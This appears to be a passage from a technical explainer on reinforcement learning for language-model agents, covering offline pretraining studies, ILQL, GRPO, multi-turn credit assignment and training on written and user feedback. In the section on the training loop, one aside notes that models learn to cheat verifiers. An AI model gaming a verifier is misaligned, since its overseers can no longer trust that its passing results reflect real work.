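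The main test used nine datasets recorded from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. GPT-2 averaged 80.1 and ChibiT 78.3, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. A model similar in design to GPT-2 but pretrained on images averaged 3.7. Two of the nine datasets, both from the Hopper robot, account for half of GPT-2's advantage over the Decision Transformer. Reid and colleagues took the Decision Transformer's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the model.

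They also trained on 1% of a set of recordings from four Atari games. Both language models had higher average scores than the Decision Transformer on every game, but the differences were often small compared with the spread between the three runs. On Breakout, for example, GPT-2 scored 287.8 ± 78.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5. On Qbert, GPT-2 scored 22.5, while Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method that learns a value function, scored much higher, at 104.2.

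Reid and colleagues claim that language pretraining makes training 3 to 6 times faster, but their timing table shows smaller speedups. On one GPU, the Decision Transformer took between 2 hours 47 minutes and 3 hours 23 minutes per task. ChibiT took 36 to 48 minutes, which is 4.2 to 4.6 times faster, and GPT-2 took 62 to 92 minutes, which is 2.2 to 2.7 times faster. Some of the difference may come from software, because the Decision Transformer was timed with its original code and the other two with Reid and colleagues' own. The times also leave out pretraining. Models of ChibiT's size took six hours on four GPUs to pretrain, or 24 GPU-hours. ChibiT then saved about 2.4 GPU-hours per task, so it takes about ten tasks to make up the pretraining time. GPT-2 doesn't require this step because anyone can download it already trained.

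Fine-tuning the whole model was necessary. When Reid and colleagues froze ChibiT's transformer layers and trained only the layers that translate inputs and outputs, its score on the medium-quality Hopper data fell from 82.1 to 57.7.

### Demonstrations in a simulated household

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on tasks that people would describe in words. In VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished homes, an agent gets a goal, such as putting two apples inside the fridge, and has up to 70 steps to reach it. A planning program with access to hidden information about the environment produced 20,000 demonstrations. GPT-2 received the goal, the objects in view and the previous actions, mostly as text, and learned by behaviour cloning to predict the planner's next action.

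The hardest test used new combinations of familiar elements. For instance, the training goals included plates and fridges, but never putting a plate in a fridge. The agent succeeded on 8.8% of these tasks with 100 demonstrations, 26.8% with 1,000 and 58.2% with 10,000. Doubling the data to 20,000 demonstrations did not change the success rate.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time:

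| Version | Familiar kinds of task | Novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| No language pretraining | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| Pretrained weights frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Goal, history and observation each averaged into one vector | 74.0% | 2.0% |

Pretraining helped only with new combinations, where it added 11.2 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 43.6%, but that figure compares the full method with older, non-transformer networks. A transformer trained from scratch achieves most of that improvement.

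### Turning failures into demonstrations

Without a planner, there may be no demonstrations to copy. Li and colleagues therefore had the agent produce its own, using a form of hindsight relabelling. This method treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. If an agent is supposed to put salmon in the fridge but puts an apple on the kitchen table, the attempt can serve as a demonstration of how to put an apple on the table. The procedure repeats three steps.

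1. Explore. The agent gets a random goal that is achievable from its starting state, and acts on a mixture of its own choices and random actions.

2. Relabel. A program searches the actions of each failed attempt for tasks the agent completed along the way. It cuts out the relevant part of the attempt and attaches the matching goal. If several attempts reached the same goal, it keeps the one with the fewest irrelevant actions.

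3. Retrain. The agent learns from the relabelled attempts by supervised fine-tuning, and the new goals join the pool for the next round of exploration.

Each update is supervised learning on stored data, but the agent keeps making new attempts, so this is not strictly offline training. The loop reached 46.7% on familiar kinds of task, 32.2% in homes with objects in unusual places and 25.5% on novel tasks. PPO with the same network scored 0% on all three, since an untrained agent almost never reaches a complete goal. Another reinforcement learning method also scored 0% despite using hindsight relabelling, so relabelling alone does not explain the loop's success. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from the planner's demonstrations, because the test tasks differed in difficulty.

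PPO did work when it started from the agent the loop had trained, raising success on familiar kinds of task from 46.7% to 53.7%. The changes on the other two tests were within the margin of error. The loop's recordings were also useful by themselves. A Decision Transformer trained on them reached 42.4% on familiar kinds of task and 16.8% on novel ones.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the relabelling depends on hand-written rules. Such rules are feasible in VirtualHome, where there are 59 types of goal and the action log names every object the agent touches. They are much harder to write for conversations, because nobody can write a short program that recognises what a failed exchange achieved. A developer could ask a language model to describe what was achieved, but the model's mistakes would then enter the training data as demonstrations.

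### Whether language knowledge explains the gains

Surprisingly, pretraining a model on Wikipedia helps it learn to make a simulated robot hop. Reid and colleagues suggested that language and trajectories share an underlying structure because both are naturally sequences, whereas an image has to be converted into one. Alternatively, pretraining on almost any data may leave the weights easy to train.

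Li and colleagues tested whether the words' meaning mattered. In one version, they permuted GPT-2's entire vocabulary, so that "put one fork on the table" became "brought wise character trees fine yet". In another, they replaced words with integer codes and trained new vectors for them. The table gives success on novel tasks.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary text | Scrambled words | Integer codes |
|---|---|---|---|
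| 100 | 8.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 500 | 22.2% | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 26.8% | 27.0% | 18.8% |
| 5,000 | 46.0% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 58.8% | 57.8% |

The agent does slightly better on ordinary text than on nonsense when demonstrations are scarce, and equally well on both when there are enough of them. Any benefit from pretraining at that point therefore does not come from knowledge of objects such as forks and tables.

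Later work further weakened the case for language on the locomotion tasks. Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, reran part of the comparison, this time including the model with random weights. On Hopper, GPT-2 scored 79.5 and the model with random weights scored 67.7. Their scores were almost identical on the other two robots (48.4 and 48.6 on one, 71.2 and 71.0 on the other). Takagi also found a possible technical reason for the image model's collapse. Training capped the size of each gradient, and the image model's gradients were usually at the cap, with a few parameters in one early layer accounting for most of their size. The failure may therefore be partly due to the training procedure rather than any deep difference between images and trajectories. Takagi did find some evidence that language helps. GPT-2 learned efficiently even without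 seeing the preceding steps, perhaps because pretraining had already supplied something equivalent.

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced Wikipedia with synthetic data that contain no knowledge. A Markov chain generated the data by moving between 100 arbitrary symbols, choosing each next symbol with fixed probabilities that were set at random and depended only on the current symbol. A Decision Transformer pretrained on these data averaged 73.6 over 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 69.9 after Wikipedia pretraining and 67.7 with no pretraining. Pretraining on symbols drawn independently at random, which leave nothing to predict, still gave 71.3. There were 20 runs per dataset, so the Markov chain's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Pretraining on the chain also needed a quarter as many updates as pretraining on Wikipedia.

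In the same work, the researchers pretrained CQL, which uses an ordinary feedforward network with no connection to language models, on randomly generated transitions. Its average score rose from 78.0 to 84.9. They suspect that pretraining on unrelated data makes later optimisation smoother, but they did not establish this.

These averages come from the end of training. Reid and colleagues had used the best score at any point during training. This is common in the field but awkward for an offline method, because finding the best point requires live attempts. Anyone training offline because live attempts are unsafe could not do this.

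Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defend language pretraining, though not in the form Reid and colleagues used. Their system, LaMo, freezes GPT-2 and trains small added matrices inside its attention layers, a technique called LoRA that adjusts only 0.7% of the parameters. It also uses more flexible input and output layers and keeps the language loss. They compared LaMo with their own reruns of the Decision Transformer and of Reid and colleagues' method:

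| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Reid and colleagues' method | LaMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, all data | 57.9 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| Locomotion, 0.5% to 10% of data | 39.4 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| Atari, all data | 182.6 | 78.2 | 226.0 |
| Tasks with rare rewards, all data | 36.5 | 23.8 | 47.9 |
| Tasks with rare rewards, 1% to 50% of data | 16.7 | 17.9 | 31.1 |

Reid and colleagues' method helped in locomotion but did much worse than the Decision Transformer on Atari and on the full data with rare rewards. LaMo did better throughout, and its lead in locomotion was much larger when data were scarce. LaMo averaged 113.6 on Atari when it was pretrained on images instead of language, close to the Decision Transformer's 117.7 in the same comparison. This fits Takagi's suspicion that the earlier collapse was partly a training problem, although the tasks were different.

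To test whether word order matters, Shi and colleagues pretrained a copy of GPT-2 on shuffled Wikipedia text. It was competitive with the Decision Transformer but fell short of LaMo on some tasks. They take this as evidence that better language ability transfers to motion control. But LaMo started from the public GPT-2, which had learned from a different and broader collection of web text, so the two models differ in the source of their text as well as its order.

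Starting from a pretrained model seems to help when recordings are scarce, but for controlling robot joints there is only weak evidence that knowledge of language is the reason. All of these experiments used GPT-2 or something smaller, so they don't settle whether that knowledge helps a much larger model that reads its situation in words. Such a model could need far fewer demonstrations because it already knows what a fridge is.

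### Learning values from recordings

Return conditioning does not combine the good parts of different attempts, and better pretraining does not fix this. Suppose two recorded attempts pass through the same midpoint. The first earns 2 before the midpoint and 0 after it, and the second earns 0 before and 3 after. Following the first attempt to the midpoint and the second from there would earn 5, but no recorded attempt does this. Return-conditioned training labels the first attempt's opening action with 2 and the second's with 3, so asking for a high return favours the second opening. A value function can learn that the midpoint is worth 3 regardless of the path to it, which makes the first opening worth 2 + 3 = 5.

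Snell and colleagues brought this to language models with a method called implicit language Q-learning, or ILQL. Each token is an action, and the value of a token a after the text h follows the rule

Q(h, a) = reward + γ · max Q(h′, a′)

where h′ is the text after the token and what follows it, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum covers only next tokens a′ that plausibly occur in the data. The last condition is essential offline. A model's value estimates for tokens nobody tried are guesses, and a maximum over all tokens would pick out the most overoptimistic guess, with no new attempt to correct it.

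ILQL approximates this restricted maximum by training a second quantity, V(h), with a loss that penalizes V more for being below Q than for being above it. Suppose two next tokens are equally common in the recordings, with values of 0 and 1. An ordinary squared loss would set V to their average, 0.5. If errors with V below Q count nine times as much as errors with V above it, V settles at 0.9. V is trained only on recorded tokens, so it approaches the highest of their values without using value estimates for other tokens. Another term in the loss lowers the values of tokens that don't appear in the data.

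The learned values then adjust the output of a separate model that learned to imitate the recordings:

π(a | h) ∝ π_imitation(a | h) · exp( β · [Q(h, a) − V(h)] )

Suppose the imitation model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, with values of 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 4, the second token's probability rises to 88%. This is runtime steering. Like SayCan, it combines a language model's probability with a learned value, but it does so one token at a time. Snell and colleagues chose it because training a policy directly on the advantages was somewhat unstable. In one experiment, ILQL learned from both toxic and non-toxic comments and produced fewer toxic outputs than supervised fine-tuning on the non-toxic comments alone, so the toxic comments were useful training data.

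ILQL needs new output layers for Q and V, which start from random weights, and its experiments used the small GPT-2. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that methods of this kind have been hard to scale to large language models, and removes the new layers. It trains the model with a modified supervised loss so that each token's probability represents its value. Training can then use all the pretrained weights, including the output layer. The paper tests the method on dialogue and on robot tasks with camera images.

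### Weighting logged conversations by their reward

A developer can also avoid value functions altogether and weight each recording by how well it went. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, used this to train models to ask clarifying questions before answering. They maximise

average over logged conversations of [ r · Σ log π(aₜ | conversation so far) ]

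where r is the reward for the whole conversation and the sum covers the model's turns aₜ. This is supervised fine-tuning in which a conversation with a reward of 2 counts twice as much as one with a reward of 1.

The formula is derived from an exact expression for the expected reward of a new policy, which is the average of u · r over conversations from the old policy. Here u is how many times more probable the new policy makes each conversation. The expression is difficult to use because u is a product over all the tokens the model wrote. Small changes in token probabilities can make u very large, and a few conversations can then dominate the average. Mukherjee and colleagues replace u with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u. With non-negative rewards, the result is a lower bound on the expected reward, and dropping the parts that do not depend on the new policy leaves the weighted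 loss. The bound is exact when the policy has not changed and loosens as the policy changes. For example, at u = 10, 1 + log u is 3.3.

Plain weighting works poorly if all rewards are similar. With rewards of 9 and 10, the model learns to imitate both conversations almost equally. A second version subtracts the average reward for the same question and divides by the standard deviation, which turns 9 and 10 into −1 and +1. Training then makes the worse conversation less likely, although the objective is no longer a lower bound. This version needs several conversations that start from the same question. A simulator can supply them, but ordinary logs usually contain only one for each question.

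Mukherjee and colleagues report that their method outperformed two forms of supervised fine-tuning and two of DPO, and they attribute this to using the size of the reward. Filtering uses the reward only to decide which conversations to keep, and DPO uses it only to decide which response was better. They used 500 simulated conversations per benchmark, so it is unclear how well the method works on logs of real users. Like the plain policy gradient, the method gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, whether or not the turn helped.

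The method needs only the text of each logged conversation and a score for it. A method that uses the ratio u also needs the probability that the old model gave to each response. If the log doesn't include that probability, the developer has to recompute it from the old model's weights.

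## Training on rewards from a live environment

A fixed log contains only the results of actions that were taken, but in a live environment the model can try other actions. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also used new attempts, but the model completed each answer before anything outside it responded. A live environment responds during the attempt, for example when a door turns out to be locked, a search finds nothing useful, or a program crashes.

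### The training loop

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the actions the agent can take, how each action changes the state, the observations the agent receives and the reward. An agent here is a model that acts over several steps. Its actions are pieces of text or tool calls, and its observations may be web pages or program output.

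1. Build the tasks and an environment that resets. All attempts at a task should start from the same state. Otherwise, a higher reward may only mean an easier start.

2. Write a verifier. For a household task, it can inspect where the objects ended up. For code, it can run tests, and for a factual question, it can compare the answer with a reference. Verifiers make mistakes in both directions. One that demands an exact match will reject "NYC" if the reference is "New York City", and one with weak tests will accept broken code. (Models also learn to cheat verifiers, which a later section covers.)

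3. Give the model a supervised start, using demonstrations, so that it sometimes succeeds.

4. Generate rollouts with the current model, usually several per task.

5. Score each rollout with the verifier.

6. Update the weights. Only the model's own tokens should count. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, exclude the text that tools return, since the policy did not choose it.

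7. Repeat from step 4 with the updated model, replacing tasks that have become too easy.

### GLAM: a language model in a text world

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, ran this loop without the supervised start in BabyAI-Text, a small simulated world. They called their method GLAM. The world consists of square rooms containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. The agent reads a goal and a description of what lies in front of it, such as a green ball three steps forward, and chooses among six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Each training episode took place in one room with eight irrelevant objects. The goals ranged from walking to an object to unlocking a door, which requires finding the key of the same colour.

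The policy was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters. Carta and colleagues computed the probability of each of the six possible commands by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, scaled the results to add up to 1, and sampled a command. SayCan uses a language model to score robot skills in the same way. The method avoids having to interpret text that isn't a valid command, but every decision takes six evaluations of the model instead of one.

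An agent received a reward of 1 − 0.9 · N/H if it completed its goal in N steps, where H was the step limit, and 0 if it failed. With a limit of 100 steps, finishing in 20 would earn 0.82. The researchers multiplied all rewards by 20 during training to strengthen the signal.

They updated the model with PPO, adding a small network on top of Flan-T5 as the value function. Each update used 1,280 decisions, collected by running 32 copies of the environment for 40 steps each. PPO made four passes over these decisions in batches of 64, for a total of 80 gradient steps, so clipping mattered much more than in InstructGPT. The whole run of 1.5 million environment steps had about 1,170 updates.

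The agent's success rate reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. The same architecture with only its word vectors pretrained stayed below 20% for all 1.5 million steps. A conventional agent that received the room as a grid of numbers instead of text reached nearly 40%.

These averages overstate the agent's overall ability because Carta and colleagues averaged over completed episodes, and easy tasks finish sooner, so they count more often. The trained agent mastered walking to objects and picking them up, but it succeeded only about 20% of the time on goals with two actions in sequence and found no reliable way to unlock doors. If all five types of task had counted equally, the low success rate on sequences alone would have kept the average below 85%.

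The researchers then changed the world without further training. The table gives success rates from their appendix.

| Test | Trained agent | Flan-T5 before training | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 89% | 11% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar names for objects | 87% | 9% | 15% |
| Invented names for objects and colours | 88% | 11% | 15% |
| New task: pick up one object, then another | 12% | 2% | 5% |
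| Synonyms for the commands | 12% | 2% | 15% |
| Walking to an object, all text in French | 2% | 3% | 30% |

(The main text instead reports a 13% drop with invented names.) The agent had learned to use the descriptions of distance and direction, so object names hardly mattered, but it had learned the commands much more literally. Carta and colleagues take the synonym result as a sign that what the agent learned about a command carries over to words of similar meaning, because the untrained model did worse. But the trained agent did slightly worse than random choice.

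They also compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the task of walking to an object. One copy of Flan-T5 learned from 400,000 of its own steps. Two others each imitated 400,000 recorded steps, one from the trained agent and the other from a program that always succeeds. The copy that learned from its own steps succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 69% for the one that imitated the agent and 73% for the one that imitated the program. With invented words, the rates were 74%, 70% and 63%, respectively. These results slightly favour learning from one's own attempts. However, the comparison used two runs per method, the imitation scores have margins of about 8 points, and imitation went through its data once while the reinforcement learning method, PPO, used every batch four times.

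GLAM could learn without demonstrations because even random commands reached the goal 15% of the time. In Li, Puig and colleagues' VirtualHome experiments, PPO had no comparable rate of chance success to learn from.

### Comparing attempts in groups

Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces PPO's costly value function with a comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the advantage

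A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model attempts a task 8 times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. The update works as in PPO, with clipping and often a KL penalty.

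If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^N + (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of attempts and p is the success rate. The next table applies this formula to groups of 8.

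| True success rate | Groups that produce an update | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | about 100 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | about 100 |

Demonstrations that raise the success rate from 1% to 10% therefore reduce the sampling needed to get a useful group by a factor of seven. Larger groups also help, but slowly. At a success rate of 1%, even a group of 64 attempts contains a success less than half the time. Song and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that, with a success rate of p, reliably estimating the direction of improvement takes on the order of 1/p attempts.

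Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also teach a behaviour that the model rarely tries. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, wanted a model to ask useful questions when solving problems with a teacher. The model learned this slowly from reinforcement learning alone, so they built dialogues in which questions replaced some of its wrong answers, fine-tuned on these first, and then applied GRPO. The model kept asking questions throughout reinforcement learning. On a test in which users reveal a problem piece by piece, it became over five times more likely to ask for clarification than before training.

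The table also shows why tasks need a suitable difficulty. A developer can estimate the success rate on each task from a few attempts and drop tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 8 answers per question for the first stage of training and discarded questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. The selection goes out of date as the model improves. A task that starts at a 10% success rate may reach 90%, where it wastes as many groups as it did at the start, and a task that was once too hard may become useful.

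*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the original model as the number of tries grew, whether the training used GRPO, PPO or a method with finer credit assignment. This suggests that the training does more than make existing successes more frequent. If it only did that, the original model should catch up with enough tries.

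### Credit over many turns

An agent may make dozens of decisions in one attempt and receive a single reward at the end. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to extend GRPO to such attempts, which is to give every response the advantage of the whole attempt. If an agent finds the right plate, washes it and then puts it in the wrong cupboard, all three decisions get the same negative advantage, such as −0.58.

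The problem is severe in the two simulators researchers use most for this work. In ALFWorld, an agent carries out household tasks through text, and *PGPO* (2026) points out that whether an action was correct often becomes clear only several steps later. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents tend to revisit pages and click on things that do nothing. If the agent still makes the right purchase, plain GRPO rewards the useless clicks.

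Chen and colleagues observed a related effect in models that answer questions with a search engine. They looked at questions that the model had answered correctly early in training with no searches, one search or two. Late in training, the model searched substantially more on all of them, and some of the extra searches led it to wrong answers.

**Rewards for intermediate steps.** A developer can reward progress, such as finding the right object, or penalise waste, but the model then learns to pursue the added reward for its own sake. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with OTC-PO, a method that adds a reward for using tools economically. On questions that need several pieces of information, OTC-PO reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's average number of searches from 3.16 to 2.06. Accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3% because the added reward discouraged necessary searches as well as needless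 ones.

Their own method does not change the reward. The model answers each question several times with the search engine and several times without it. If it can answer correctly without searching, one such answer becomes an extra training example. If it needs to search, the example is a correct attempt with the fewest searches. Accuracy rose to 46.8% with 2.60 searches. This method suits tools that the model can do without, but a household robot cannot do its task without acting, so the same comparison cannot show that opening the fridge was unnecessary.

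**Learned critics.** A value function, which practitioners also call a critic, can estimate how promising the situation is after each turn. The basic quantity is

δ = reward + γ · V(next situation) − V(present situation)

Suppose the agent with the plate starts with an estimated 40% chance of success. Finding the plate raises this to 70%, putting it in the wrong cupboard lowers it to 20%, and then time runs out. With no discount, the three values of δ are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.2, so the agent gets credit for finding the plate even though the attempt failed.

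PPO usually blends each δ with the later ones, using a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantages are the three numbers above. At λ = 1, they depend on the final outcome and become −0.4, −0.7 and −0.2, so training discourages even the good first move. A low λ assigns credit more precisely but depends more on the critic's accuracy. Carta and colleagues used 0.99, so their critic served mostly as a baseline.

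*Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each turn as one action, whereas standard PPO for language models treats each token as one. This made training more stable in experiments on several tasks and model sizes. The experiments also suggested that the critic needs a higher learning rate than the policy, and that PPO benefits more from a wide variety of tasks in each batch, while GRPO benefits more from extra attempts at each task. *ProAct* (2026) uses a Monte Carlo critic, which needs no learned network because it estimates values by averaging the results of sampled continuations. It combines this critic with either PPO or a step-level form of GRPO.

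**Grouping at the level of turns.** *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which needs no critic. It finds situations that recur across attempts at the same task and compares what the agent did there. Suppose that in four attempts the agent reaches a closed fridge while holding an apple. In two it opens the fridge and eventually succeeds, and in the other two it walks away and fails. Within this group, opening the fridge gets an advantage of +1 and walking away gets −1. GiGPO uses this comparison alongside the one between whole attempts. It improved on GRPO by more than 12% in ALFWorld and more than 9% in WebShop, and added less than 0.002% to the training time, since it reuses attempts that GRPO needs anyway.

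The method depends on situations recurring. They do in a simulator with a few rooms and fixed descriptions, but two conversations rarely reach exactly the same point. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes that two situations with the same summary can leave different work to do. For instance, one agent at the fridge may have already washed the apple, while another still has to. *GAGPO* (2026) kept GiGPO's training settings and changed only how it assigns credit. In ALFWorld, its step-level advantages varied less and had fewer extreme values, which made the updates steadier.

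### Written feedback

A verifier that returns pass or fail provides at most one bit of information per attempt. Many environments can provide much more, such as the error message from a failed program or a reviewer's comment on the line where a proof goes wrong. Recent methods try to train on this text without first reducing it to a number.

Song and colleagues study feedback that is available during training but not during use, when people want a good answer the first time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to write critiques. The Llama model answered, received a critique and answered again. Ordinary GRPO over both turns improved the second answer but usually not the first, because the model learned to respond to a critique rather than to give a first answer that didn't need one.

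Their first remedy, self-distillation, trains the model to give the revised answer directly, without seeing the critique. To compute each revised answer's advantage, Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first answers, whereas GRPO usually subtracts the average reward of the revised answers. Suppose 2 of 8 first answers are right, and all 8 are right after the critique. GRPO's usual baseline would be 1, so every advantage would be zero even though the critique fixed every wrong answer. With the first answers' average of 0.25 as the baseline, each revised answer gets an advantage of +0.75.

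The model wrote the revised answer after seeing the critique and would have been less likely to write it without it. Correcting for this exactly requires a ratio of probabilities, like the u that Mukherjee and colleagues had to replace, and this ratio is just as unstable. Leaving the correction out biased the updates but gave better results.

The second remedy trains the model to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can then learn from many tokens after a failed attempt, instead of from a single reward of zero. The table shows accuracy on the first answer. The mathematics results come from models trained on the DAPO problem set.

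| Test | Before training | GRPO, one answer | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path, a puzzle | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, competition problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24, harder competition problems | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains are very large on puzzles and small in mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. Replacing the critique with a sentence on whether the answer was correct made self-distillation much less effective, so the content of the critique mattered. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from a stronger model. A developer training the strongest available model could not reproduce that part of the improvement.

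Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the current model as the teacher instead of a stronger one. They give the model feedback on its attempt, such as a runtime error, and compute its next-token probabilities. They then train the model to match those probabilities without the feedback. Each token has its own target, which helps with credit assignment. If the environment returns only a score, a successful attempt at the same task can serve as feedback on a failed one. They report better results than standard reinforcement learning both with detailed feedback and with only scores.

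Luo and colleagues use feedback as an instruction, putting it before the question and training the model to produce the answer that received it. This is return-conditioned training with words in place of numbers. When the model is used, the instruction asks for an answer that would earn praise, such as one a reviewer would call correct and clear. In a second stage of training, the model answers new questions with this kind of instruction, receives fresh feedback and trains on the new answers and feedback.

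With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second, so most of the improvement came from new attempts rather than the recorded ones. GRPO reached 38.4% using scores from the same AI reviewer. The model had learned what the feedback meant, since it scored 68.5% on MATH500 when the instruction was praise and 17.1% when it was harsh criticism.

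Despite the paper's title, the method still used numbers. The researchers had to know which answers were correct to select questions for the first stage, and they used scores to choose the praise. Written feedback also made training unstable in a new way. When the praise included comments on conciseness, answers grew shorter with each round, so the researchers removed comments about length.

Unlike Song and colleagues, Cook and colleagues aim to make the model better at using feedback during a conversation. A teacher model, which knows the solution, comments on each of the student model's wrong attempts for up to four turns, and the whole conversation earns a reward of 1 if the student solves the problem. A discount of 0.7 per turn gives turns further from the solution less credit. After GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model kept improving for up to ten turns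 of feedback. Fine-tuning on successful conversations was much less effective. Single-turn GRPO with groups four times as large matched the multi-turn training on the first answer but fell behind as conversations went on.

The effect carried over to mathematics problems that users reveal piece by piece. The original model solved 62.7% of these, the model from single-turn reinforcement learning 63.7%, the one fine-tuned on successful conversations 67.1%, and the one from multi-turn reinforcement learning 69.9%. The teacher did not need to be stronger than the student. A copy of the same model with access to the solution worked about as well in training. (The skill also transferred to programming, and a later section takes up how to test for transfer of this kind.)

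### What such training needs

The published figures in this table describe research projects with models of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. The task counts for ALFWorld and WebShop come from *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026), the attempts per update from *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), and the limits on length from *GAGPO*.

| Setting | Tasks | Attempts | Longest attempt |
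|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3,827 | 128 per update (16 tasks, 8 attempts each) | 50 steps |
| WebShop | 12,000 instructions, 1.1 million products | 128 per update (16 tasks, 8 attempts each) | 15 steps |
| Conversations with a teacher (Cook and colleagues) | 2,000 | 8 per problem | 4 turns |
| Mathematics with written feedback (Luo and colleagues) | a collection of 251,000 | 8,192 per round (2,048 questions, 4 answers each) | 1 answer |

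By these figures, one update in WebShop takes 128 attempts of 15 steps, or 1,920 responses. With the published limits of 512 tokens per response and 4,096 per prompt, the model writes at most about 1 million tokens and reads at most about 8 million. In ALFWorld, an update can take up to 6,400 responses. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts at every task, only one or two of the 16 groups will contribute to the update.

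A run of 120 updates, an assumed but modest length, would need 15,360 attempts. A simulator can run them in parallel, but a single physical robot that needed five minutes per attempt would take 53 days of continuous operation, plus the time to put everything back in place.

GLAM reports its hardware use in unusual detail. Each run with the 780-million-parameter model used eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. Four copies of the model, on two GPUs each, split the scoring of commands. The experiments took 18,880 A100 GPU-hours in total, or about 98 days on one eight-GPU machine. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $38,000, even though the model was small and the environment had only six commands. Much of that compute went to comparisons and repeated runs that a developer with one application would not need.

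Reinforcement learning's share of total training compute is harder to estimate. Projects like these start from a model that someone else has pretrained, so their own compute figures don't include pretraining. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took under 2% as much compute as its pretraining, but it received a reward for every response, while an ALFWorld agent may need 50 responses to get one. Slow tools also add waiting time, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

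Building the environment may take more resources than running it. Li, Jin and colleagues describe hand-built simulators as resource-intensive and limited to a narrow range of situations. They distinguish two ways of automating the work: programs can generate environments as code, with explicit rules and checks, or a neural network can simulate the environment by predicting what each action would lead to. Code gives more dependable feedback, while a network can produce situations nobody programmed but may get them wrong. According to their survey, methods for checking whether a generated environment is correct are well established, but there has been much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and faithfulness to the real setting.

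Adapting something that already exists takes less work than building an environment from scratch. Carta and colleagues took an existing grid world, with its tasks and rewards, and added a program that describes it in words. Cook and colleagues needed no simulator, because they turned mathematics problems with known answers into conversations in which a second model played the teacher.

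## Training on feedback from deployed users

A simulated household or shop can reproduce the things an agent acts on, but the person who asked for the work is much harder to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give this as a reason the software company Cursor trains its coding agent on real customers' reactions. A company with a deployed product can collect these reactions at little cost. However, they are harder to interpret than a contractor's rankings, because most users are trying to get something done and have not agreed to judge anything.

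### From behaviour to reward

The developer picks something that users do and assigns it a number. Each choice can mislead in its own way.

| What the user does | Usual reward | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects a suggestion | Positive or negative | Users may accept code and delete it a minute later |
| Leaves an edit in place | Positive | Perhaps nobody has checked it |
| Complains or rewrites the request | Negative | The user may have changed their mind |
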